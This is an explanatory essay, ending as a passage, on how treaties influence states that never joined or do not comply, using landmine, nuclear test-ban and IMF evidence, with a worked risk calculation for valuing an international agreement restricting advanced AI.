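# How treaties affect states that never joined or do not comply, and what this means for valuing AI agreements

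## What a simple estimate of a treaty's value leaves out

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. As a rule, it binds only the states that join it, but it can also affect how other states behave. A government that never joined may stop buying a weapon because its allies have given it up, or may speed up its own programme because its rivals have slowed theirs. A government that joined and cheats may cheat less than it would have liked. These effects all bear on a treaty's value, including that of an international agreement to restrict advanced AI, which some of the states that matter most might refuse to join.

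A *party* is a state bound by a treaty it has ratified or acceded to. A *non-party* is a state that the treaty does not bind, including one that signed but never ratified. A *non-compliant party* is a party that breaks some or all of the treaty's rules.

### The formal chain

The simplest way to value a treaty in advance is to multiply. Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of climate law, wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015) that the effectiveness of an international regime depends on the ambition of its provisions, the level of participation and the degree of compliance, an idea he credits to the economist Scott Barrett. Add the chance that the treaty comes into being at all, start from a level of risk, and the result is the *formal chain*:

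reduction in risk = R × A × S × C × E

Suppose that some catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if states do nothing together. The calculation then runs as follows.

| Factor | Value | Running product (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| R: risk without a treaty | 10% | 10 |
| A: chance of adoption | 20% | 2 |
| S: share of the risk under the parties' control | 60% | 1.2 |
| C: compliance of the parties | 70% | 0.84 |
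| E: share of the risk that the rules remove where parties obey them | 50% | 0.42 |

On these numbers the treaty is worth 0.42 percentage points: on average, the risk falls from 10% to 9.58%.

The inputs are invented, but published work on AI has comparable estimates for two of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chip hardware to back up AI agreements, treats a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination as roughly consistent with survey answers. For the chance of adoption, the campaign group ControlAI has published a guess about its own campaign for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts the odds of winning a ban at about 10% if the group could spend $50 million a year, and about 30% at $500 million.

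The odds in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* are rough guesses. In the forum discussion, one of its authors explained that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. He had started by listing the barriers to a ban and giving each a probability, but stopped because anyone can push the product down as far as they like by adding more barriers. He went with his gut instead, though the exercise had lowered his number a bit. The formal chain has the same weakness, because each extra factor below one shrinks the answer.

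The factors also affect one another. Bodansky's example is legal force, which may improve compliance but discourage states from joining or lead negotiators to make weaker promises. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change partly because its emission targets were binding. So writing stricter rules to raise E may also change A and S.

Another gap is that the estimate counts only reductions in risk from parties that obey the treaty once it is in force. If the treaty comes into force, non-parties account for 4 of the 10 points of risk and parties for 6. We can read 70% compliance as meaning that compliant parties account for 4.2 of those 6 points and non-compliant parties for the other 1.8. The rules remove half of the 4.2, which is 2.1 points, and a 20% chance of removing 2.1 points is worth 0.42. The estimate leaves unchanged the non-parties' 4 points, the non-compliant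 parties' 1.8, and all 10 points in the 80% of cases where the treaty never enters into force.

Averaged over both outcomes, the treaty acts on 0.84 points of risk, and the estimate sets its effect on the other 9.16 at zero. That zero results from the multiplication and isn't based on any evidence. If the treaty, or the campaign for it, lowered the remaining risk by just 1%, that would add about 0.09 points, more than a fifth of the original estimate. If it raised the remaining risk by 5%, that would cancel the whole gain.

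An *indirect effect* is any change in conduct that a treaty, or the attempt to make one, causes but the formal chain does not count. Indirect effects can raise or lower a treaty's value. In the same forum discussion, one commenter argued that warnings about AI had already led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race in the same way. Another hoped that the public would create a global taboo on the research, like the one on human cloning, which would make a treaty much easier to enforce.

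### How a state joins, and how it gets out

Much of the evidence on indirect effects comes from treaties on weapons, and four of them come up again and again:

- The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that their victims set off.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and commits the five nuclear powers it recognises to pursue disarmament.
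- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which dates from 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy the ones they have.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the general rules on how such treaties begin and end. Negotiators first adopt a text, which does not bind any state. (The "chance of adoption" in the formal chain instead means the chance that the treaty enters into force with the expected parties.) Governments then sign. A treaty can provide that signature alone is binding, but the big arms treaties also require *ratification*, in which a state formally declares its consent, usually after a vote in its legislature. A state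 that did not sign can often *accede* later, with the same result.

Even ratification has no full effect until the treaty's *entry into force*, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications or accessions, and it took from 1969 to January 1980 to enter into force. The Mine Ban Treaty was much faster, with 122 countries signing it in 1997 and entry into force by 1999, according to HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026), from the research service of Canada's parliament.

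The CTBT's negotiators set a much harder condition for entry into force. All 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors at the time of the negotiations must ratify, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them does, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Under the Vienna Convention, a state is a party only once the treaty is in force for it, so the CTBT strictly has no parties despite its 179 ratifications. A is therefore still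 zero after thirty years, and the formal chain gives the CTBT a value of zero.

*Withdrawal* ends a state's obligations for the future. The CTBT would let a party leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized its supreme interests" (quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later*, 2026). Five parties to the Mine Ban Treaty used a similar six-month procedure in 2025. Withdrawals can also end a treaty altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI agreement with commentary, cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded for an unlimited time. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the terms. The formal chain has no factor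 for how long a treaty lasts, so anyone who uses it has to include duration in C or leave it out.

*Suspension* pauses the obligations while the state remains a party. The Vienna Convention allows it if the treaty itself does, if all the parties consent, or, in some cases, in response to another party's serious breach. If a breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, as it might in an arms treaty, any of them may suspend its own performance. States' compliance is therefore not independent, since one violation can give all the other parties lawful grounds to suspend their obligations. A breach does not, however, justify suspending provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

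In July 2025, Ukraine told the other parties to the Mine Ban Treaty that it was suspending the treaty's operation. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the parties rejected the suspension at their December meeting. The treaty has no suspension clause, and it allows withdrawal only for countries not in an armed conflict.

### What the law asks of states outside

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party (a "third state") unless that state consents. For an obligation, the consent must be express and in writing. The zero that the formal chain gives to non-parties is therefore close to right legally, although custom and signature can each create duties without ratification.

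Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require both elements. A treaty rule can match a customary rule because the treaty wrote down an existing custom, settled one that was forming, or started a new practice that states came to accept as law. The difference matters for valuing treaties because, if the custom already existed, non-parties would have had the same duty without the treaty.

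The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the clearest illustration of how treaty rules can reach non-parties. When Djibouti took France to the International Court of Justice over legal assistance in a criminal case, neither country was a party to the Convention, but the Court applied its article on interpretation as customary law. *Customary International Law through Treaty Consensus* (Enabulele, 2024) uses the case to make this point.

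Such rules are mostly technical, and few states have much reason to resist them. When states do resist, the test is hard to pass. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf cases* of 1969, the Court accepted that a treaty rule might become custom if participation in the treaty was very wide and representative and included the states "whose interests were specially affected". But it held that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed had not become custom and did not bind West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state that objects clearly and persistently while a custom is forming is also exempt from it. The states that own a weapon are the most important ones for a ban to reach, but they are also the best placed to keep the ban from becoming custom or to exempt themselves from it.

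The rule that applies to states outside a treaty can be much weaker than the treaty's own rule, as it is for landmines. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its parties from ever using anti-personnel mines. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, part of a Red Cross study of customary law, found a customary rule that anyone who uses landmines must take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects. For anti-personnel mines, that rule covers states that have not yet adopted a total ban.

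The other duty comes from signing a treaty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For the CTBT, this duty applies to the United States and China, which signed but never ratified, but not to India, Pakistan or North Korea, which never signed. The duty is weak because a government can end it with an announcement, and the formal chain leaves it out.

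### Norms and stigma

Law is only part of why a state might hold back. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. *Stigma* is the social penalty for being seen to do something that a norm condemns.

A bus queue shows the difference between a norm and stigma. Usually no law says that people must board in the order they arrived, but everyone expects it, and that expectation is the norm. The stigma is the glares and muttered remarks directed at a person who pushes in. Someone who slips in unnoticed breaks the norm but faces no stigma. Someone else may wait her turn with nobody watching because she thinks it right, so the norm can work without stigma. Similarly, stigma against a state depends on others detecting what it did, while a norm can influence a state even when nobody would find out.

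Neither requires a binding text. In his Carnegie Council essay, Bodansky points to the Helsinki Declaration of 1975, which was explicitly not legally binding and which he ranks among the most successful human rights instruments. Its regular review conferences gave campaigners inside the Soviet bloc something to organise around and kept outside attention on their governments. He also argues that legal form increases stigma, because states judge a broken treaty more harshly than a broken political promise. He concedes that researchers have found this difference nearly impossible to measure, because they cannot vary an agreement's legal form while holding everything else constant.

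Some of the conduct surrounding weapons treaties looks like the effect of norms. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula, but for years it produced no new ones and, by Abramson's account, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. States have tested nuclear weapons only 10 times since the CTBT opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 times in the five decades before, and the CTBTO credits the treaty with creating a global norm. But the CTBTO exists to promote the treaty, and the Cold War had ended a few years before the signing, so the drop in testing is not enough on its own to show that the treaty created a norm. UN officials regard the restraint as fragile. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament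 chief, warned that any return to testing could trigger tests by others.

The formal chain counts none of this restraint, which is a mistake only if the treaties caused it. Would these states have behaved the same way without a treaty? If not, should an estimate of an AI agreement's value count such indirect effects, including those that increase the risk?

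## The ways a treaty can reach a state it does not bind

Anyone claiming that a treaty restrained a government that never joined it needs some idea of how it could have done so. The usual suggestion is stigma, but a government can also be constrained by its own public statements, lose its suppliers, face awkward questions from its own legislators, or have less use for the weapon after a rival disarms. A treaty can also weaken restraint, as when production moves abroad, governments resist out of pride, or states outside the treaty see a chance to gain an advantage over those inside it. A government that lays fewer mines looks much the same whichever route is responsible, but the routes leave different traces in the record that researchers can look for, such as a denial, a lost contract or a parliamentary bill.

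### Stigma and status

Stigma can deter a state that never ratified a treaty from using the weapon it bans. When enough governments renounce a weapon, using it sets a state apart. If a use is detected, other governments and campaign groups condemn it, and the user loses something, perhaps an ally's support or its leaders' standing at home. Leaders who expect that loss avoid using the weapon when the gain isn't worth it.

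Concealment can be a sign that stigma has reached a state. A government that saw nothing wrong with a weapon would have little reason to hide its use from anyone but the enemy, so denials and attempts to blame rebels suggest that it expects a penalty. They don't show that it uses the weapon less, because stigma can lead a government to hide its use instead of reducing it. A fall in acknowledged use can then be mistaken for a fall in actual use.

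In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink give the standard account of how a norm becomes strong enough to carry a penalty. A few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, start by persuading governments one at a time. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker who helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for the rule that armies must spare medics and the wounded. After a critical mass of states has adopted a norm, others follow quickly in a *norm cascade*, though many norms stall before then. Eventually people may stop debating the norm at all.

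Finnemore and Sikkink's clearest numbers are for women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more adopted it over the next twenty years, including states where nobody at home was pressing for it. From cases like this, they conclude that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. For landmines, they put the tipping point at May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban.

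It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. They think Britain and France, both landmine producers, may have helped set off the cascade by backing the treaty in mid-1997. The cascade happened even without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it, so the one-third figure is a pattern researchers found in past cases, not a threshold a campaign can aim for.

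Finnemore and Sikkink give three reasons why states follow others in adopting a norm. Governments want to look legitimate, partly because citizens judge them by what foreigners say. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect the keenest adopters to be states that are unsure of their international standing or whose rulers' legitimacy is under threat at home. If they are right, such non-parties should be much easier to move than others, and a great power that is secure in its status would be among the hardest to shame. That is a problem for arms treaties, because the great powers usually own most of the weapons.

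Richard Price's 1998 study of the landmine campaign, *Reversing the Gun Sights*, examines where the stigma on mines came from. Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000) summarises Price as arguing that campaigners took away the legitimacy of mines by moving authority over the question away from states. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite Price on how campaigners mobilised people with graphic images of injured bodies. Rutherford, himself a mine survivor and campaigner, gives a similar account. He writes that as late as 1994 all states agreed that landmines were legal. In his account, campaigners used casualty statistics and victims' stories to turn a military question into a humanitarian one, and governments then had to argue on those terms.

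Shaming may matter less than these accounts suggest, at least early on. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) studied the mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China opposed both. Petrova argues that the early joiners wanted to be seen as leaders, and that campaigners won them over more by praising them than by shaming the states that held back. She also argues that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it. One possible explanation is that Canada could lead on mines, and Norway on cluster munitions, because the powers that usually run arms talks didn't want to lead these.

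Her timing also differs from Finnemore and Sikkink's. When Canada announced in April 1996 that it would host a meeting on a ban, 29 states, or 15% of the total, had called for an immediate ban. That is half the share that Finnemore and Sikkink thought necessary.

Petrova's finding is only partly encouraging for anyone hoping to influence non-parties. It suggests that a small group of willing states can get a treaty going quickly. But praise works on governments that want to lead, and the holdouts have already turned that role down. A treaty that spread through praise may therefore have recruited nearly every state that praise can recruit. Moving the rest would then depend on shaming, which contributed less to the treaty's early spread.

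### Rhetorical entrapment

A government that doesn't want to join a treaty often says that it shares the treaty's aims. It gives up nothing by saying so at the time, but critics then quote the statement whenever the government acts inconsistently with it, and the government has to explain itself. Renouncing the aims would be embarrassing, so it may make a concession, such as a moratorium on exports or a promise to join one day. Critics treat each concession as the new minimum and press for more, a process called *rhetorical entrapment*.

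A norm is visible in the explanations states give for departing from it. Finnemore and Sikkink use the American position on mines as their example. If there were no norm against mines, the United States would have had no need to justify keeping them in South Korea. They treat this as evidence that the norm exists and consider separately whether it changed conduct, since otherwise the same observation would count as both the norm and its effect. Rutherford includes the incoherent arguments of governments opposed to a ban among the things that kept attention on the issue.

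Bower's 2015 article *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that each new treaty sits inside a larger body of law and shared expectations, which puts pressure on parties and non-parties alike. This could explain why a government that rejects a treaty may still feel a need to justify doing so.

The treaty banning landmines gets much of its force from older law that non-parties already accept. Armies had long accepted that they must distinguish civilians from soldiers and must not cause needless suffering. In the 1970s, according to Rutherford, the Red Cross decided that landmines broke both rules. A state that never agreed to ban mines has still agreed to spare civilians, so once most states have declared that mines harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, it has to explain why its own mines are different. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a similar case, citing Price's finding that the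 link between chemical weapons and poison, which states had already outlawed, helped to sustain the ban on chemical weapons.

This implies that entrapment should be weak where a treaty has no older law to build on, or where the non-party never accepted that law. Entrapment should also affect the excuses a government gives. Saying "We are not a party" suggests little pressure, much less than saying "Our mines switch themselves off and don't endanger civilians."

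Governments can also avoid a treaty's influence. *Norms Without the Great Powers* (Bower, 2017) finds, according to a review in E-International Relations, that several non-parties support an eventual complete ban, while others use alternative legal structures to narrow the norm. For mines, the obvious alternative is the landmine protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines without banning them. A government that follows these weaker rules can claim to have dealt with the problem, which shifts the argument from its conduct to which treaty is the right one.

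Bower nonetheless thinks it was reasonable to go ahead without the great powers. After imagining what would have happened with their support, Bower concludes that proceeding without them "has not, on balance, been detrimental" to getting rid of mines, as quoted in E-International Relations. This is a considered judgement, but it can't settle the matter because it relies on a history that didn't happen.

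### Do states follow norms only when it is cheap?

Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, reply that states honour a norm only when they give up little by doing so. Landmines fit this account quite well. Rutherford calls their military value dubious and says that most professional armies had been using them less. He also accepts that realism can explain which states signed the treaty and which did not, but objects that it can't explain how a ban got onto the agenda. This is a reasonable defence of his thesis about campaigners, but he concedes a lot on whether the treaty changed what states did.

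The two sides are closer than they sound. Let B be the military benefit of using a weapon on some occasion, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and s the cost of the condemnation that follows. A calculating government uses the weapon when

B > p × s

If p is 50% and s is 10 units, the government gives up every use worth less than 5. A treaty that doubles s raises this threshold to 10, so it prevents only uses worth between 5 and 10. For a country facing invasion, B might be 100, and the treaty makes no difference. A realist can accept this reasoning, and so can Finnemore and Sikkink, who reject the idea that norms and rational choice are opposites and describe campaigners as rationally working out how to change what others want.

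They disagree about how large s can get and whether B is fixed. Rutherford argues that campaigners *taught* governments that mines were less useful than they had thought. If so, governments gave up less by abandoning mines, partly because of the campaign. But a government that gave up mines for that reason has no commitment to the norm, and it could change its mind after one war in which mines proved useful. The effect goes further in Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, in which people no longer debate the norm, because officials would then never do the calculation. That would be the most valuable effect a treaty could have and the hardest to observe, since a government that never considers a weapon leaves no record of rejecting it.

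### Markets and supply

A treaty can also affect a non-party that doesn't care about the norm. Firms in party states stop making the banned item or its parts. Exporters lose their licences, and banks decide the business isn't worth the legal risk. Allies that have joined refuse to store the weapon or take part in operations that use it. The non-party then has to pay more, build its own industry or go without.

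The evidence for this would be refused licences, cancelled contracts and rising prices. Their timing should follow ratification by the *supplier* states, whatever the non-party was saying at the time. The non-party would probably not talk about humanitarian principles, and it would look for other suppliers.

How much this achieves depends on how many countries can make the item. It is poorly suited to mines, which a description quoted by Rutherford calls the low-technology, low-cost choice of militaries short of cash. An army that can't import such a weapon can usually make it. A treaty would have much more leverage over something that only a few firms can produce, if their governments join. The important parties would then be the ones that control supply, even if they would never have used the weapon themselves.

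### Domestic politics

Legislators and campaigners in a non-party can judge their own government by a precise standard that other governments have accepted, so they don't have to devise and defend their own. They ask ministers why the country falls short, table a bill that copies part of the treaty, or try to cut funding for a weapon the treaty covers. The government may give way on some points to avoid a fight over the whole treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink describe people who hold a minority position at home using international norms to strengthen their case.

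This channel leaves a good paper trail of bills, parliamentary questions and budget amendments. The strongest evidence is a law that uses the treaty's definitions in a country that hasn't ratified it. The channel needs a legislature that can defy the government and a press that can report on it, so it should have little effect in an autocracy. An autocrat might still worry about looking like an outcast to his own citizens, but that effect belongs under stigma.

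Domestic campaigners may still matter after the tipping point in the case of weapons, even though later adopters of women's suffrage acted without them. Those late adopters mostly had weaker reasons to resist than a military power has to keep a weapon it relies on, and domestic pressure may be one of the few things that can still influence such a state.

### Reciprocity, and when it turns into its opposite

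Some weapons are worth having mainly because a rival has them. If a treaty leads the rival to give them up, a non-party has less need for its own and may cut back too. It would be acting out of self-interest rather than following a norm, so it need not think the weapon wrong or face criticism for having it. It does need to believe that the rival has really disarmed, so a treaty with inspections can be useful to a state that never joined.

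If a non-party is reciprocating a rival's restraint, its conduct should change when the rival's does, rather than on the treaty's dates, and should reverse if the rival starts again. The UN disarmament chief's warning about a return to nuclear testing describes such a reversal.

The same restraint by a rival can also tempt a non-party to press ahead. Which of these happens depends on what the weapon is for, as some invented payoffs for the non-party show (higher is better):

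| Kind of weapon | Non-party's choice | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly a counter to the rival's weapon | Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| | Build | 2 | 1 |
| Most useful against a rival without it | Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| | Build | 5 | 1 |

If the rival builds, the non-party gains 1 by building too, whichever weapon is involved. Now suppose that a treaty makes the rival abstain. With the weapon that is mainly a counter, the non-party's best choice switches to abstaining, so the treaty stops both programmes while binding only the rival. With the other weapon, the non-party's gain from building rises from 1 to 2, so the treaty gives it more reason to build and leaves the rival unable to respond without breaking or leaving the treaty. This is the *military advantage* of staying out, and it shows up as a non-party that speeds up as the parties slow down.

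Both kinds of reasoning can exist in one government. A defence ministry may see an opening while the foreign ministry sees a chance to save money, and outsiders may not know which view has won until the budget comes out.

### Leakage and backlash

*Leakage* occurs when parties cut back on a restricted activity and non-parties do more of it as a result. It can happen through prices, without hostile intent. If parties stop buying an item, its price falls and non-parties can afford more of it. If parties stop selling it, its price rises and producers elsewhere expand to fill the gap, though buyers may still end up with less overall. Skilled people and investment can also move to non-parties.

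Leakage is usually measured as the increase among non-parties divided by the cut among parties. In the worked example of the formal chain, a treaty in force removed 2.1 percentage points of risk. If a quarter of that leaked, non-parties would add back about 0.53 points, and the treaty's expected value would fall from 0.42 points to roughly 0.32. This assumes that the activity is equally dangerous everywhere. If non-parties are less careful, a leakage rate well below 100% could cancel the whole benefit.

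If leakage occurs, non-parties' output or imports should rise after the parties' cuts, in the same products and often from the same firms. Growth that began before the treaty is weaker evidence, because those producers might have expanded anyway.

*Backlash* occurs when stigma backfires because a government's leaders find that defying outside condemnation is popular. The weapon becomes a symbol of independence, and giving it up would look like surrender. The desire for status can push states towards weapons as well as away from them. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing states sometimes buy advanced arms more for prestige than for fighting. A government that feels stigma hides the weapon, whereas one that benefits from condemnation displays it openly and mentions the treaty when it does. A rise in open displays after a treaty is therefore a bad sign, even if the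 number of weapons hasn't changed yet.

### The treaty or the campaign that produced it

Many of these channels can operate before a treaty exists. Campaigners can shame governments, legislators can pass national bans, and firms can leave a business they expect to become illegal. People can easily credit a treaty with changes that its campaign had already brought about.

The landmine record shows how much can happen first. Belgium banned mines by national law in March 1995, more than two and a half years before the treaty opened for signature. In May 1996 governments strengthened the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Rutherford attributes to the public support that campaigners had visibly built up. The supplement to Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* counts the states behind a ban at each stage:

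| Date | States | How they showed support |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Statements or national policies |
| October 1995 | 21 | Statements or national policies |
| April 1996 | 34 | Statements or national policies |
| October 1996 | 50 | Attending the Ottawa launch conference |
| June 1997 | 97 | Endorsing the Brussels Declaration |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signing the treaty |
| December 1998 | 130 | Signing, including 8 later signatures |

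The measures get more demanding over time, so the early and late figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, 97 states, nearly 80% of the number that signed in December 1997, had committed themselves before negotiators agreed a text. The treaty can't have caused that support, but the prospect of one may have, because governments that endorsed the Brussels Declaration knew that a treaty was coming and that early supporters would get the credit. Support also isn't the same as conduct, and many of these states had no plans to use mines anyway.

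Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing a norm into formal rules, such as a treaty, clarifies what counts as a violation and gives states procedures for coordinating their disapproval. Campaigners can then cite an article of the treaty, where before they could only appeal to decency. But Finnemore and Sikkink also note that women's suffrage spread around the world without such rules, so a treaty isn't always necessary.

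The expected benefit depends on whether the norm's effect requires a treaty in force or comes from the campaign itself. Suppose the norm leads the states likely to stay outside to cut their 4 points of risk by 5%, or 0.2 points. If only a treaty in force can have this effect, and the chance of adoption is 20%, the expected reduction is 0.04 points. If the campaign alone has this effect, the full 0.2 points count whether or not a treaty follows. A donor deciding whether to fund a campaign should count the effects of both the campaign and the treaty, but a government deciding whether to ratify a finished text should count only what its ratification adds.

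The same goes for harm. If a campaign for a ban alarms some governments into building first, the damage begins before any treaty exists, and it is just as large if none ever enters into force.

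## How to tell a treaty's effect from what would have happened anyway

A treaty's effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without it, but nobody can observe what they would have done. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the ideal experiment as a second world in which the NPT never existed. Researchers can't build that world, so they usually compare parties with non-parties. This comparison misleads if the two groups were different from the start or if the treaty also changed the non-parties.

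The essay describes three governments that all appear in the data as NPT parties without nuclear weapons. The first never wanted the weapons and joins because it gives up nothing by doing so. The second wants them but gives in to pressure from its allies, and inspectors then make a secret programme too difficult. The third joins under leaders who don't want them and later gets leaders who do, but by then expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third governments, and the data don't show this difference. Asking the governments doesn't help, because each has a reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb.

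### What a good compliance record shows

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little threat of punishment. They concluded that most violations are administrative failures, which advice and money can fix better than sanctions can. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time will choose easier music, so the lack of mistakes doesn't show that the cuts did no harm. Similarly,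 states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

Governments also choose the terms of the treaties they join. Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties require only "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway, and they call the size of that departure the *depth* of cooperation. Some of their best examples are from arms control. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze launchers for land-based missiles at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second let their nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%, which was close to what both were planning. Later agreements cut much more, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's achievement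 by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

They also give a reason to expect shallow treaties where enforcement is weak. In their model, two countries charge each other 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. States that can't punish each other would therefore choose small cuts and then comply almost perfectly.

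For the formal chain, this means that C, the compliance of the parties, and E, the share of risk that the rules remove, should be chosen together. A treaty that only writes down existing plans can have a C of 100% and an E of zero. A high compliance rate is therefore no evidence that treaties achieve something, though the argument doesn't show that they achieve nothing.

### Screening and constraining

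A *selection effect* is the bias that arises because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. The clearest dispute about its size concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports.

Among up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, states that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and the others did so in 76%. Most of that 50-point gap can't be due to the article. The political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences such as economic growth and currency reserves, and found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 points less likely. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that some important differences can't be measured,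 including how committed a government is to open markets. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, researchers learn little about the drug by comparing the two groups afterwards.

The timing supports her argument. The share of future accepters with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they accepted the article. The IMF also tended to encourage members to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

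To account for the unmeasured differences, von Stein modelled a state's decision to accept together with its later conduct. If states whose acceptance the data can't explain also behave unusually well for reasons the data can't explain, the two probably share a hidden cause. She found this pattern among the accepters. After she allowed for it, the article made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. By her estimate, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect found by the standard method. In her view, the article mainly screens states and does little to constrain them once they accept it.

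Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that are likely to comply and change how they behave. Joining is politically difficult, so mostly governments that expect to comply will join. But if circumstances change, a government that has staked its reputation on a promise will try harder to comply than one that never promised. They also count compliance before joining as an effect of the treaty, because a government may improve its record in order to join.

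Their statistical objection is quite damaging. They reran von Stein's model without the selection correction, changing nothing else, and the estimated effect rose by only about 4 points. Most of the difference between her result and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. Even with the smallest estimates, they add, a country that had restricted payments a year earlier had a 24% chance of doing so again if it had not accepted the article, and an 11% chance if it had.

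Their alternative was *matching*, which works as follows:

1. Estimate each state's chance of joining from everything observable about it, including signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. This estimate is its *propensity score*.
2. Pair each state that joined with one that had a similar score and didn't join.
3. Compare how the two behave afterwards.

The scores averaged 43% for the states that accepted and 2% for those that did not, so most of the second group were not useful for comparison. Simmons and Hopkins found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 accepting states. In the year after acceptance, restrictions were 24 percentage points less likely among the accepting states than among their matches, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points.

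That interval is very wide, and the pairs leave out about a third of the states that joined. Simmons and Hopkins also matched on conduct in the four years before acceptance, which removes the early compliance that they say should count in the treaty's favour. Most importantly, matching assumes that no unmeasured difference remains within the pairs, which von Stein doubts. Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching can't measure hidden selection, and suggest studying the pairs closely to find out what the data missed.

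Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran a kind of placebo test in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of matters such as torture and literacy, which have little or nothing to do with trade rules, and added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor to each model. By chance, membership should have appeared to matter in about 10% of the models, but it did in 34%. Matching lowered this only to 31%, removing 14 false results and creating 12 new ones. A treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to affect 27% of the same outcomes. A statistically significant result is therefore weaker evidence of a treaty's effect than it seems, even after matching. The same caution applies to studies of weapons treaties, such as Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), which used matching to estimate the NPT's effect.

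### When the non-parties change too

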